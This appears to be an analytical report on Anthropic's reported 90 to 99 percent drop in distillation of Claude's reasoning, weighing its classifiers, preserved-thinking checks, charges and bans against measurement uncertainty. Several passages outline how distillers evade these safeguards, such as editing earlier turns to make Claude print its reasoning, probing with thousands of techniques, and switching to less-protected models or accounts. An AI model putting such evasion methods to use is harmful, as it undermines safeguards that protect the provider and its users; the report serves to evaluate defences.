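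In practice, a classifier's errors probably aren't independent. A company that makes teaching software might ask Claude in every request to show its working, and a classifier that wrongly flags one of those requests is likely to flag many. Checking for evidence of coordination, such as shared payment methods, would help protect such a customer from a mistaken ban.

### Missed attempts and the bioweapons comparison

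A false-positive rate doesn't measure the miss rate, the share of extraction attempts that the classifier fails to catch. A classifier that never flagged anything would have a false-positive rate of zero and miss every attack. Neither 许 nor 杨 reports a miss rate for the new classifier, and Anthropic gave none for its earlier detection systems in February or September. The 10 percent in the example is invented.

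Neither report directly addresses how much distillation traffic the classifier misses, but both compare its robustness with that of other safeguards. 杨 quotes Anthropic as saying that the system's robustness is "roughly equivalent" to that of the safeguards that stop Claude from helping to make biological weapons. 许 describes it as "close to" that level. Robustness usually means how hard a safeguard is to get around, so the comparison suggests that Anthropic considers the classifier strong. Neither report quantifies this robustness.

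Equal robustness against bioweapon builders and distillers wouldn't give equal protection. Someone who wants to build a biological weapon might benefit from a single dangerous answer, while a distiller gains almost nothing from one leaked passage of reasoning and needs a method that works thousands of times. Occasional misses are therefore less serious for distillation, but distillers have a strong reason to search for a method that the classifier consistently misses.

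Anthropic described such a search in September. An unnamed laboratory sent more than 12,000 test requests, each with a different technique for extracting Claude's reasoning. Anthropic's defences rejected the vast majority. The laboratory then launched a larger attack using the techniques that had worked. Suppose 1 percent of the 12,000 techniques succeeded, leaving the laboratory 120 to choose from. Anthropic could accurately report a miss rate of 1 percent for the test, yet miss nearly everything in the larger attack until it recognised those techniques. Even a published miss rate would therefore need a date and a description of the attacks it was measured on.

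### Tens of thousands of bans

Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, but these could amount to only a few big networks. The February campaigns alone used about 24,000 accounts, and a single proxy network had more than 20,000.

The speed of the fastest bans, under two hours in 许's account, is more informative. At Alibaba's peak rate of nearly 3 million exchanges a day, a network of accounts could make up to 250,000 exchanges in two hours. If nothing had blocked those requests, the distiller would already have collected a lot of data before the ban, but the same accounts couldn't continue for months. A ban wouldn't necessarily stop the distiller. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, the traffic quickly moved to another group.

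Partly for this reason, Anthropic said in September that it tries to trace suspicious proxy activity to an organisation instead of banning accounts one at a time. It can then act against all of the organisation's accounts together. Two hours seems too short for much of that investigation, so the fastest bans probably come from automated signals or from links to a campaign Anthropic has already identified.

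Anthropic can also ask for proof of identity when it detects signs of abuse such as unauthorised resale, and it bans accounts that don't provide it. This gives wrongly suspected customers a way to keep their accounts. Neither 许 nor 杨 reports how many of the bans were mistaken or how many accounts Anthropic later restored.

### Who counts as a distiller in the figure

Anthropic defines distillation attacks just after giving the 90 to 99 percent figure, but it doesn't say there which signals it uses to count an account as a distiller's. 许 and 杨 don't report a rule either. Anthropic might count every account that the classifier catches trying to extract reasoning, only accounts that Anthropic has linked to a coordinated campaign, or only campaigns that it has traced to a named company.

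The choice could change the result by several percentage points. In the invented figures below, the defences work best against the named laboratories, which Anthropic presumably watches most closely.

| Source of extraction | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigns by named laboratories | 800 million | 20 million |
| Campaigns by unidentified operators | 150 million | 60 million |
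| Individual accounts with no known campaign | 50 million | 40 million |

Counting only the named laboratories gives a reduction of 97.5 percent. Adding the unidentified campaigns lowers it to about 92 percent, and including the individual accounts lowers it to 88 percent, just below Anthropic's range.

Anthropic most likely counted all the campaigns it detected, whether or not it could identify the company responsible. Its definition requires a large covert campaign, which excludes a lone programmer curious about Claude's reasoning, but doesn't require Anthropic to know who is behind the campaign.

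## How do the safeguards limit the reasoning that can be extracted?

Bans and classifiers work only if Anthropic recognises a distiller or an extraction attempt. The other main defence, preserved thinking, is a set of rules about when Claude may read a thinking block. The API applies these rules without judging the developer's intent, so this defence doesn't depend on Anthropic recognising either one.

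### A thinking block in a two-turn conversation

Suppose a developer's program uses Claude to fix bugs. In the first turn, the program sends the API a system prompt (standing instructions, such as "change as little code as possible"), a list of tools that Claude may ask the program to run, and a message containing the buggy code. Claude reasons about the bug and then asks the program to run a test. The API returns this request with a thinking block. According to Anthropic, the block's signature field holds an encrypted copy of the full reasoning.

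The program runs the test. In the second turn, it sends the whole conversation back to the API, including the thinking block, with the test result added at the end. The signature lets the API verify that Claude generated the block, according to *Thinking encryption*, a documentation page from AWS, the Amazon cloud business that also sells access to Claude. If the block passes the remaining checks, Claude gets its earlier reasoning back.

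With encryption alone, the developer can still choose which model to send the block to, which account to send it from, and what conversation to put around it. Preserved thinking restricts each of these choices.

### The three checks

| Check | Claude can read the block if | If the check fails | Reuse that Anthropic wants to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The current model produced it, or can read blocks from the model that did | The API drops the block and continues | Moving reasoning from an advanced model to a less capable one with weaker safeguards |
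| Unchanged context | The system prompt, tools and earlier messages are the same as when Claude produced it | The API returns an error or, if the developer has chosen this, drops the block | Editing the conversation to make Claude print its reasoning |
| Account | It comes from the same account or a linked one | The API drops the block and continues | Moving harvested conversations to new accounts after a ban |

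The model check mostly lets reasoning move up to more capable models but not down. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, Claude Fable 5.1 can read blocks from Claude Opus 5, but Opus 5 can't read blocks from Fable 5.1. Otherwise, a distiller could collect reasoning from the newest model and take it to an older one that was easier to trick. Zhipu switched to Opus 4.6 for its weaker cyber safeguards, which suggests that distillers do choose models this way. Anthropic doesn't charge for blocks that fail the check, and they stay in the developer's copy of the conversation, so Fable 5.1 can read them again if the conversation returns to it.

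The check on context is the strictest. If anything before a thinking block has changed, that block and every later one become invalid. Anthropic says distillers commonly alter earlier turns, which could get Claude to decrypt its reasoning and print it. The check applies regardless of why the text changed, so a distiller can't get past it by making a request look innocent. Dropping the block doesn't help either, because Claude then answers without seeing the reasoning.

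This check doesn't cover text that comes after the block. In the program-repair example, the test result is new text, which the check must allow for the conversation to continue. A distiller could leave the earlier turns unchanged and ask for the reasoning in a new message, but the two-stage classifier is meant to catch that kind of request. The context check also didn't apply by default to older API accounts when Anthropic published the 90 to 99 percent figure.

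The account check is also meant to protect privacy. The reasoning in a transcript can contain private information that nobody notices because it is encrypted, and the check helps keep that information private if someone shares or leaks the transcript. Accounts in the same organisation are linked automatically, so colleagues can still pass conversations to each other.

The account check makes bans more damaging to distillers. Suppose a distiller has saved 10,000 unopened thinking blocks when Anthropic bans its account. The distiller could otherwise open a new account and keep trying to extract the reasoning, but the check stops a new, unlinked account from getting Claude to read any of those blocks. The protection was narrow in October, though. In his summary of the post, 许 mentions it only for Claude Sonnet 5.5.

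### Making failed attempts expensive

A distiller can tolerate a very low success rate if failures cost nothing, and for a time they cost very little. An earlier version of *Refusals and fallback*, Anthropic's documentation page about requests that its classifiers block, said that Anthropic didn't charge for a request blocked before Claude had written anything. Such a request also didn't count against the account's rate limits, which cap how much an account can send in a given time.

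The current version of Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists three categories of blocked requests that Anthropic resumed charging for on 24 September: requests for Claude's internal reasoning, requests that could help develop competing AI models, and requests that could enable biological harm. Requests blocked for cybersecurity reasons are still free if Claude hasn't written anything, presumably because that classifier makes more mistakes. The page refers to "low volumes of false positives" in the charged categories, which is vaguer than the 0.1 percent threshold 许 reports.

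The effect of the charge depends on how often distillers fail. Suppose it costs 25 cents to have Claude read a conversation and 5 cents to have it write out a passage of reasoning (both prices are invented). If blocked requests are free, each successful extraction costs 30 cents, however many attempts it takes. If Anthropic charges for them, the distiller pays 25 cents for every attempt:

cost per success = (reading cost ÷ share of attempts that succeed) + writing cost

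| Share of attempts that succeed | Cost per success, blocked requests free | Cost per success, blocked requests charged |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $0.30 | $0.55 |
| 5% | $0.30 | $5.05 |
| 1% | $0.30 | $25.05 |

At a 5 percent success rate, a million passages would cost about $5 million instead of $300,000. A large laboratory could afford that, but it might well look for a cheaper source. The cost is a weaker deterrent to distillers who use stolen credit cards, because someone else pays until the card stops working.

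Blocked requests now also count against rate limits, which may matter more to a distiller who isn't paying. Consider an account that is limited to 1,000 requests an hour and succeeds on 5 percent of them. Previously, blocked requests didn't use up the limit, so the distiller could in principle keep trying until 1,000 requests had succeeded. Now it gets 1,000 attempts an hour, of which about 50 succeed.

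Anthropic also tightens the usage limits of accounts that keep trying to extract reasoning, according to 许, who doesn't say how many attempts trigger this or how low the limits go. If Anthropic cut the limit in the example to 100 requests an hour, the account would get about five successes an hour. The distiller could open more accounts, but each one takes some effort and gives Anthropic another chance to notice the network.

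### What the safeguards cost legitimate developers

The context check applies regardless of motive, so it also affects developers who edit conversations for good reasons. A program might update the date in its system prompt, delete old test results to save space, or add a tool halfway through a task. Many programs also replace old messages with a summary when a conversation gets long, which developers call compaction. Anthropic thinks compaction on the developer's side is probably the most common reason programs need changing.

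Anthropic offers two features to replace these edits. One is its own compaction, which summarises older turns and keeps the most recent ones word for word. The other lets developers add or remove tools without changing earlier turns. Both are still in beta, and developers who use Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft have to check whether their platform offers them. People who use Anthropic's own products, such as its coding tool Claude Code, don't need to change anything.

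Developers with older accounts may not realise that their software is affected, because they can test a program without seeing errors that customers with their own, newer accounts get straight away. Anthropic provides a setting that marks the thinking blocks that would fail on a newer account, without changing how the program runs.

The quickest fix is to let the API drop the invalid blocks, but this can be expensive. In the program-repair example, Claude might have used 3,000 tokens to rule out parts of the code. Without that reasoning, it may have to redo much of the work, and the developer pays for the new tokens. Anthropic warns that dropping blocks can significantly increase output and recommends it only as a stopgap. A proper fix can save money because the API can more often reuse its stored copy of a conversation whose earlier turns haven't changed. Some developers who used to rewrite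 their conversations on every turn could therefore pay less than before.

Wrongly blocked requests can cluster in one developer's traffic, as with the teaching software that asks Claude to show its working. According to Anthropic, common triggers include prompts that tell Claude to fill in a reasoning section before it answers or to keep a running log of its reasoning. If the classifier blocked 1,000 of one developer's requests overnight, the developer would pay $250 at the invented reading price and get nothing for it.

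Anthropic advises developers to ask Claude for a short explanation, the evidence behind a result or a summary of what it did, or to use the readable summaries of its reasoning. It recommends a fallback model for some other kinds of blocked request, but not for reasoning extraction. A developer whose reworded request still fails has to contact support.

The most serious harm would be a false accusation. Cornelißen (2026), in the German news item *Destillationsvorwurf gegen einen API-Kunden*, describes an anonymous post of 24 November on the technology forum Hacker News. The poster said that Anthropic had accused their company of distilling Claude and had given it 24 hours to prove otherwise. They said the company trains no models, and suspected that its automated tests had led to the accusation because they run every time the company changes its AI settings.

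Tests like these could plausibly look like distillation, because they send large numbers of similar prompts. But the story is unverified. The writer didn't publish Anthropic's message or rejoin the discussion, and Anthropic had not commented publicly by 26 November.

Since 20 October, platforms and resellers have been able to tell Anthropic which customer each request is for, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*. Anthropic can then restrict or ban that customer instead of the whole organisation, so enforcement should do less damage to companies that serve many customers. This wouldn't have helped the company in the Hacker News post if its own tests really were the trigger.

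### How much did each safeguard contribute?

At the start of the October post, Anthropic credits the 90 to 99 percent drop to "these methods" together. The Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle also attributes it to the new measures as a group, and 许, who describes the defences layer by layer, gives no separate percentage for any of them. These sources therefore give no good basis for saying how much preserved thinking or the classifier alone cut extraction.

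Dividing the drop among the safeguards would be difficult even with Anthropic's data. Suppose distillers were extracting one billion tokens a month, and that, used alone, preserved thinking would let 30 percent through, the classifier 20 percent, and the limits and charges 50 percent. If the three work independently, together they let 3 percent through, a 97 percent reduction. But the reduction attributed to each depends on the order in which Anthropic adds them. Preserved thinking would block 700 million tokens a month if added first and 70 million if added last.

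| Safeguard | Tokens stopped if preserved thinking comes first, then the classifier, then limits and charges | Tokens stopped in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Preserved thinking | 700 million | 70 million |
| Classifier | 240 million | 400 million |
| Limits and charges | 30 million | 500 million |
| Total | 970 million | 970 million |

Preserved thinking is equally strong in both columns, but it gets a tenth as much credit in the second because the other safeguards have already stopped most of the extraction. Expressing each reduction as a factor avoids this problem. Preserved thinking cuts extraction by a factor of about 3.3, the classifier by 5, and the limits and charges by 2. Together they cut it by a factor of about 33, whatever order they are applied in.

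This works only if the safeguards are independent, and Anthropic's probably aren't. Some may block the same attempts. Two safeguards that each stop 90 percent of extraction would together stop 99 percent if they were independent, but only 90 percent if they stopped exactly the same attempts. Others make each other more effective. Charging for blocked requests does little if the classifier rarely blocks anything, and the account check matters most when Anthropic bans accounts quickly.

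Anthropic could measure each safeguard's contribution most cleanly by randomly assigning accounts to different combinations of safeguards and comparing how much reasoning distillers extracted under each. Testing every combination of three safeguards would require eight groups, and Anthropic would have to deliberately leave one group without any of them. It would also have to assign whole networks of accounts together, or distillers would shift their requests to the accounts where extraction was easiest.

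The rollout allows a rougher comparison between new accounts, which had the context check, and older accounts, which did not. Anthropic started with new accounts because it saw the most distillation-related abuse there, so the two groups already differed. Comparing accounts opened just before and just after the cut-off would reduce that difference, although distillers could still have moved to older accounts.

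Anthropic could also run its own attacks on Claude with one safeguard switched on at a time, to measure how much preserved thinking and the classifier each lower the success rate. This would show much less about the limits and charges, which work largely by discouraging real distillers from making as many attempts.

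## Which time periods and Claude models does the figure compare?

Anthropic dates its progress only to "recent months" in the paragraph of the October post that gives the 90 to 99 percent figure. Deccan Chronicle's sentence about reasoning tokens compares current extraction only with extraction "before". Neither 许 nor Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026), a news item from the day after the post, gives a start or end date for either period. Both name Claude models when describing the safeguards, but neither ties the figure to particular models.

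The "after" period must end by 12 October and include at least some of the new defences, and the "before" period must start earlier than those defences did. Anthropic introduced the defences in stages, as Radar Digital also notes, so no single day separates the two periods.

### Dates of the safeguards and model releases

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days before the post |
|---|---|---|
| 23 February | Anthropic announces that it has built several classifiers to detect distillation | 231 |
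| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 | 125 |
| 24 July | Anthropic releases Opus 5 | 80 |
| 31 August | Cut-off date: accounts created from now on count as new for the context check | 42 |
| 1 September | Anthropic releases Fable 5.1, the first model with the context check | 41 |
| 22 September | Anthropic releases Opus 5.5, also with the context check | 20 |
| 24 September | Anthropic resumes charging for some blocked requests | 18 |
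| 7 October | Anthropic releases Haiku 5.5 | 5 |
| 12 October | Anthropic publishes the 90 to 99 percent figure | 0 |

The release dates come from Chinese news reports: 凤凰网's *实测Claude史上最强模型Fable 5，普通人慎用* (2026) for Fable 5, 钛媒体's *Opus 5 反超 Fable 5，Anthropic 的定价牌局被打乱了？* for Opus 5, and 凤凰网's *Claude最强Fable 5.1发布！8项屠榜，最高降价45%，反蒸馏机制上线* (2026) for Fable 5.1. The dates for Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 come from headlines on the financial news site that published 许's summary. All these reports use Beijing time, which puts each release a day later than in California, where Anthropic is based.

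Sonnet 5.5 is harder to date. We know Anthropic had released it by 12 October because 许's summary of the post covers it. It probably came out after Opus 5.5. An early version of Anthropic's developer documentation lists only Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 as models with the context check, and a later help page adds Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5.

When Anthropic published the figure, the context check had therefore been running for just under six weeks on Fable 5.1 and less than three on Opus 5.5. The measurement presumably covered a slightly shorter time, because Anthropic needed time to write the post. The check also applied to almost nobody at first, because on 1 September the accounts that counted as new were less than two days old. Its coverage grew as people opened accounts, and probably grew faster among distillers, who had to replace the accounts that Anthropic banned.

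Anthropic resumed charging for blocked requests only 18 days before the post, so any measurement of all the defences together covers less than three weeks. This may be why Anthropic, as Radar Digital reports, acknowledges that it has not yet faced a highly sophisticated and persistent attempt to get around the full set of defences, and doesn't know how long the results will last.

Fixes for individual weaknesses may also have contributed to the drop. Academic researchers described a way to recover hidden reasoning from commercial APIs, and the cryptographer Matthew Green told OpenAI and Anthropic about it, according to the newsletter weijinresearch.

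### When the classifier began

The two-stage classifier is one of the main defences, but its start date is uncertain. In February, Anthropic already had classifiers to detect attempts to make Claude write out its reasoning, and was still developing other safeguards to make Claude's outputs less useful for distillation.

By June, Anthropic was also intervening in suspected distillation. On his blog, the programmer Willison (2026) quoted the company's text on the launch of Fable 5, which mentions "interventions for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation attempts" that users could see. The current classifier also blocks requests openly, so the June system may have been an early version of it or even the same one, but the quoted text isn't enough to tell.

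Anthropic's help page on preserved thinking describes the context check as an addition to existing measures, including "enhanced distillation classifiers" and restrictions on moving reasoning from advanced models to weaker ones. So an improved classifier was probably running before September.

The starting date matters because it determines whether the classifier was already lowering extraction during the "before" period. In an invented example, distillers extract one billion tokens in May. Anthropic introduces the classifier in June, and monthly extraction falls to 400 million by August. The September safeguards then cut it to 20 million. That is a 98 percent drop from May but a 95 percent drop from August, because the August comparison leaves out the classifier's effect over the summer.

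Anthropic's phrase "in recent months" is slight evidence for an earlier baseline, such as May. The context check and the charges were both less than six weeks old, so "months" would somewhat overstate the period if the figure covered only their effects.

### Which safeguards covered which models

The table shows the models and safeguards as they most likely stood on 12 October. The column headings refer to three checks. The model check stops older or weaker models from reading a model's reasoning, the context check stops people from editing the conversation before a thinking block, and the account check stops unlinked accounts from using the block.

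| Model | Two-stage classifier | Model check | Context check (new accounts only) | Account check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Opus 5.5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Yes | Probably | Unclear | Yes |
| Haiku 5.5 | Not named | Probably | Unclear | Unclear |
| Fable 5 | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Opus 5 | Yes | Unclear | No | No |
| Opus 4.8 | Not named | Unclear | No | No |

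The classifier column follows 许 and Radar Digital, who both name the same five models, seemingly as examples, so the classifier could also cover Haiku 5.5 and Opus 4.8. It is unclear whether the context check applies to Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, because 许 mentions it only for Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5. Anthropic's help page lists all four, but it was updated after October. The same page supports the noes in the last column, since it still doesn't include those models in the account check. Fable 5 is marked "partly" because Fable 5.1 can read its thinking blocks but Opus 5.5 can't.

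The table leaves out usage limits, charges and bans, which neither 许 nor Radar Digital links to specific models. It also leaves out Mythos 5.1, a version of Fable 5.1 that Anthropic offers only to vetted cybersecurity and life-science organisations. According to Anthropic's documentation, Mythos 5.1 doesn't run the context check, perhaps because distillers would find it hard to get access.

Every model a distiller could easily use lacked at least one protection. A distiller could edit conversations on Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 with an old account, and on Fable 5 and Opus 5 with a new one. The classifier could still catch the attempt on all four models.

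### Do older models count in the total?

Anthropic writes about distillation attacks "on Claude" and doesn't limit the figure to recent models when stating it, so the total seems to include every Claude model on sale.

Older models were still available to distillers in the "after" period. As of its 30 October release notes, Anthropic still supported Opus 4.8 and had scheduled only the end of the model's fast mode. Opus 4.8 also seems to have been a major target earlier in the year. Zhipu targeted it in June, before Anthropic released Opus 5.

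If the total includes older models, extraction from them must have fallen as well. Suppose 20 percent of the earlier harvest came from models that the new safeguards didn't reach, and distillers kept extracting the same amount from them. Even if the safeguards stopped all extraction from every other model, the total would fall by only 80 percent. More generally:

largest possible reduction = 1 − (current extraction from unprotected models ÷ total extraction before)

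Extraction from the unprotected models can't exceed a tenth of the old total if the drop is 90 percent, or a hundredth if it is 99 percent.

Bans and tighter usage limits could have brought extraction from older models below these levels, as could the classifier if it covers those models. Distillers may also have lost interest in them, but a new release alone probably wouldn't have reduced extraction that much. Even MiniMax, which moved traffic to a new model within a day, apparently kept more than half of it on older ones.

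Alternatively, Anthropic may have compared only certain models, such as Fable 5 in August with Fable 5.1 in late September. Extraction from Fable could then have dropped by 90 percent while extraction from Opus 4.8 stayed the same. The phrase "lower than it was before" fits a comparison of two dates better than a comparison of two models, but it doesn't rule out the latter. O'Shei's account of OpenAI's later test is much clearer because it names the model behind each percentage.

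The total might also exclude some of the services that sell Claude. Radar Digital says the figure is based on Anthropic's estimates of the tokens extracted "on its platform". This could mean only the API that Anthropic runs itself, or Claude wherever customers use it, including through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The context check covers accounts on all of these, so Anthropic can apply defences there in some way, but it may not have included them in the count.

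### The models changed between the two periods

Even with exact dates, it would be hard to tell how much of the drop came from the safeguards. Anthropic released at least three models in the six weeks before the post, so distillers were probably attacking different models at the end of the period than at the start.

A new model can change the number of extracted tokens without stopping any attacks. According to 凤凰网, Fable 5.1 performs about as well at low or medium reasoning effort as Mythos 5 did at its highest settings. A distiller who switched to Fable 5.1 at a lower setting might get equally good reasoning in fewer tokens. If the average passage shrank from 4,000 tokens to 2,000, an 80 percent drop in successful extractions would be enough to produce a measured drop of 90 percent. But distillers may well have kept the highest setting to get as much reasoning as possible.

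Other effects of the new models would have increased extraction. Fable 5.1 made it 75 percent cheaper to have Claude reread text that the API has stored, which helps anyone who sends the same long conversation repeatedly. Distillers also tend to want the newest capabilities, as MiniMax's quick switch suggests, so the new releases should have raised demand for Claude's reasoning during the "after" period. If they did, the figure understates the safeguards' effect, because the safeguards also offset that extra demand.

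### Most accounts were exempt at first

Accounts created before 31 August were exempt from the context check unless the developer turned it on, which a distiller had no reason to do. If distillers gradually lost their older accounts to bans, the check would have affected more distillers each week. The measured reduction would then depend heavily on which weeks Anthropic counted.

Suppose distillers extracted 100 million tokens a week in August. Over the next six weeks, as the check reached more of them, they extracted 60, 40, 20, 10, 4 and 2 million.

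| "After" period | Average per week | Reduction from August |
|---|---|---|
| All six weeks | 23 million | 77% |
| Last four weeks | 9 million | 91% |
| Last two weeks | 3 million | 97% |
| Last week | 2 million | 98% |

All four results come from the same decline, but the first is well below Anthropic's range and the other three are inside it. If extraction fell gradually, Anthropic probably measured the "after" period near the end. That would be a reasonable way to describe the current situation, but the period would be very short, perhaps only a week or two. If extraction fell sharply in early September, the choice of weeks would matter much less.

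Distillers who kept older accounts could have slowed the decline. But Anthropic saw the most abuse among new accounts, so older ones were probably a smaller part of the problem, at least before the exemption made them more valuable.

### Campaigns come in bursts

Distillation campaigns are so irregular that one month's activity is a poor guide to the next. For example, a "before" period that included the ten-day cleaning stage of Zhipu's June campaign would show much more activity from Zhipu than one that began just after that stage.

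Alibaba's numbers illustrate how much the choice of baseline can matter. Its affiliated operators averaged about 1.6 million exchanges a day between May and July, with a peak of nearly 3 million. If their activity had later fallen to 200,000 exchanges a day, the reduction would be about 88 percent from the average and 93 percent from the peak. This calculation is only an illustration because it uses exchanges rather than reasoning tokens.

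A large campaign can also end for reasons unrelated to the safeguards. Suppose distillers collect a billion tokens each month, and a campaign responsible for 800 million of them stops because the lab has enough data. If the safeguards halve the remaining 200 million, the total falls by 90 percent, to 100 million, even though the safeguards prevented only half of the extraction that would otherwise have continued.

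This example is deliberately extreme, and distillers probably had good reason to continue in September because there were new Claude models to copy. But a few laboratories accounted for most of the traffic Anthropic has described publicly, so one laboratory's schedule can noticeably change the total.

A longer "before" period would average out the bursts, but it would also be more likely to include months when distillers were attacking older models or when Anthropic had fewer defences. A short period just before 1 September would avoid most of those months, but it could easily include one campaign at its peak or miss another altogether.

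### Changes since October

Anthropic has since extended the context check. It released Claude Fable 5.2 in early November (Mowshowitz, 2026). According to Anthropic's help page, the check applies to every API account, whatever its age, on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Both models also have the account check. Distillers can therefore no longer avoid the context check on Anthropic's newest models by using an old account.

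Older accounts are still exempt from the context check on Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, so Anthropic can compare these models with Fable 5.2. If older accounts extract much less from Fable 5.2 than from Fable 5.1, the context check is a plausible reason, but distillers with older accounts could also be choosing Fable 5.1 because it is easier to attack.

OpenAI has adopted a similar rule. O’Shei reports that its API drops protected reasoning when someone edits an earlier message in the conversation.

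Anthropic does not appear to have updated the 90 to 99 percent figure. Its release notes for 20 to 30 October describe new tools for enforcing its rules but give no new measurement of extraction, and the help page gives none for the extended check. The figure predates that check, so it can't show how well the check works.

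## How much could undetected or displaced extraction change the figure?

Both totals behind the 90 to 99 percent figure leave out any extraction that Anthropic failed to recognise. This makes the figure wrong only if the share Anthropic missed changed between the two periods. If it recognised 80 percent of extraction both before and after the new safeguards, both totals are a fifth too small, but the percentage drop is still right. However, the safeguards may well have changed the share that Anthropic recognised.

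### One measured drop, many possible true drops

In the formulas below, D is the number of extracted reasoning tokens that Anthropic detected and U is the number it didn't detect. The digit 0 means before the safeguards, and 1 means after.

measured reduction = 1 − D1 ÷ D0

true reduction = 1 − (D1 + U1) ÷ (D0 + U0)

Anthropic can calculate the reduction only in the extraction it detects. In a hypothetical example, detected extraction falls from 100 million tokens a month to 5 million after Anthropic adds safeguards, so it reports a 95 percent drop. But it had missed another 20 million tokens a month before the safeguards. The true drop also depends on how much that undetected extraction changed afterward.

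| Undetected before | Undetected after | Total before | Total after | True reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 0 | 120 million | 5 million | 96% |
| 20 million | 1 million | 120 million | 6 million | 95% |
| 20 million | 7 million | 120 million | 12 million | 90% |
| 20 million | 20 million | 120 million | 25 million | 79% |
| 20 million | 40 million | 120 million | 45 million | 62.5% |

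If undetected extraction stays at 20 million, the true drop is about 79 percent. If it doubles because distillers move to methods Anthropic doesn't recognise, the true drop is 62.5 percent. Even a true drop of 90 percent requires undetected extraction to fall by about two thirds.

Undetected extraction matters most at the top of Anthropic's range. If detected extraction starts at 100 million tokens and another 20 million go undetected in both periods, a measured drop of 90 percent is really 75 percent, and a measured drop of 99 percent is really 82.5 percent. Detected extraction falls to 10 million tokens in the first case and 1 million in the second, but the total harvests are 30 million and 21 million. A claim of 99 percent therefore requires much better detection than a claim of 90 percent.

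### Did undetected extraction fall too?

There is good reason to think undetected extraction also fell, because the context check in preserved thinking applies whether or not Anthropic suspects anyone, so it also stops distillers Anthropic has never noticed. But the check did not cover most accounts by default in October, and the other measures depend more on detection.

Anthropic may also now detect a smaller share of the extraction that gets through. A classifier blocks the attempts it recognises, so the attempts that still succeed are disproportionately ones it doesn't recognise. The laboratory that sent Claude more than 12,000 test requests was sorting techniques by whether they were blocked.

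Anthropic must have some way to find extraction that it failed to block, or it would have had almost nothing to count on the models that the classifier protects. For example, it could review a banned account's full history, or compare Claude's replies with the original reasoning, which outsiders don't have. Some of the remaining 1 to 10 percent may also come from models that the classifier doesn't cover.

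Investigations after the fact take time, and investigators have had longer to examine the "before" period. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes an operation to extract hidden reasoning from OpenAI's models. The earliest activity OpenAI observed was in the first week of July, and it wrote that it had "recently" identified the campaign. The operators may therefore have worked for weeks or months before OpenAI understood what they were doing.

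If Anthropic's investigations are similarly slow, its count for the last weeks before the October post was probably incomplete. Suppose Anthropic eventually finds 95 percent of extraction, but only 60 percent within two weeks. If true extraction fell from 100 million tokens to 10 million, Anthropic would have counted 95 million for the earlier period and 6 million for the recent one. It would then report a drop of about 94 percent instead of 90 percent. A later recount of the same weeks would correct this, but Anthropic doesn't appear to have published one.

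### One detector or two

Anthropic wrote in its September report that it had strengthened its extraction classifiers alongside the launch of Fable 5 in June 2026. If the "before" period includes earlier months, Anthropic had to either use the counts it made at the time or recheck stored records with the newer classifiers.

The choice of detector can change the measured drop even if nothing else goes wrong. In the invented figures below, distillers actually extracted 200 million tokens before the safeguards and 10 million afterwards, a 95 percent drop. The old detector finds half of all extraction and the new one finds 90 percent.

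| Method | Detected before | Detected after | Measured reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each period's own detector | 100 million | 9 million | 91% |
| Old detector for both periods | 100 million | 5 million | 95% |
| New detector for both periods | 180 million | 9 million | 95% |

Measuring each period with its own detector understates the safeguards' effect, because the new detector finds extraction that the old one would have missed. Anthropic would get the right figure by using the old detector for both periods.

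Using one detector for both periods is therefore the better method, but it has its own bias. Anthropic builds its detectors by studying past attacks, so a new detector probably recognises old techniques better than ones distillers have only just adopted. If the detector found 90 percent of the earlier extraction but only half of the later extraction, the counts would be 180 million and 5 million, and the measured drop would be 97 percent when the true drop was 95 percent. Stored records could also have gaps, for instance if some customers' contracts stop Anthropic from keeping their requests.

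When Anthropic gives the figure in the October post, it doesn't say which method it used, and 许 doesn't mention the question in the summary. The phrase "early evidence" would fit either method.

In February, Anthropic attributed just over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek. In September, it attributed more than 12.1 million to the lab over 14 days in July, about 80 times as many. DeepSeek may have greatly expanded its operation, or Anthropic may have missed most of the earlier traffic. Both probably happened to some extent, but the two counts don't show how much each contributed.

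### How quickly distillers move

A distiller who stops extracting reasoning from Claude may be getting training data elsewhere. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours, which is the best evidence of how fast distillers can change course. It must have been able to change the target of a very large operation without rebuilding it.

MiniMax was moving to a better model, though, and nothing suggests that it moved because of a safeguard. Zhipu's switch from Fable to Opus 4.6 and another American laboratory's model is more relevant, because Zhipu's employees chose those models for their weaker safeguards. They wanted cyber capabilities and encountered cyber safeguards, so the case doesn't show how distillers respond to the newer protections for reasoning, but it would be surprising if distillers were less willing to switch models to avoid those.

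The full set of safeguards had been running for 18 days when Anthropic published its figure. If other distillers can move as fast as MiniMax, they had plenty of time to go elsewhere, and some of the drop may reflect their departure.

### Where the extraction could have gone

How displacement affects the figure depends on where the distillers went. If they moved to older Claude models and Anthropic counts all of its models, their extraction stays in the total and the figure is unaffected. If Anthropic compared only its newest models, a distiller who moved from Fable 5.1 to Opus 4.8 would seem to have stopped. Older models were attractive enough to attack on a large scale. Alibaba's campaign, the largest that Anthropic has measured, targeted the reasoning of Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

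Cloud platforms raise the same problem, because proxy networks already use them alongside Anthropic's own API and could easily move more requests there. Suppose distillers extract 80 million tokens a month through Anthropic's API and 20 million through cloud platforms. After the safeguards take effect, they extract 4 million through the API and 36 million through the platforms. A count of the API alone would show a 95 percent drop, although total extraction from Claude fell by 60 percent. This is an extreme case, because the context check also applies on the cloud platforms, and Anthropic may well include them in its count.

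When distillers leave Claude for competitors' models, Anthropic can fairly report the drop in extraction from Claude, but total extraction across the industry could fall far less. For example, distillers might take 100 million tokens a month from Claude and another 100 million from other companies' models. If extraction from Claude falls by 95 percent, to 5 million, and distillers replace 60 million of the lost tokens elsewhere, total extraction falls by only 17.5 percent, to 165 million tokens a month.

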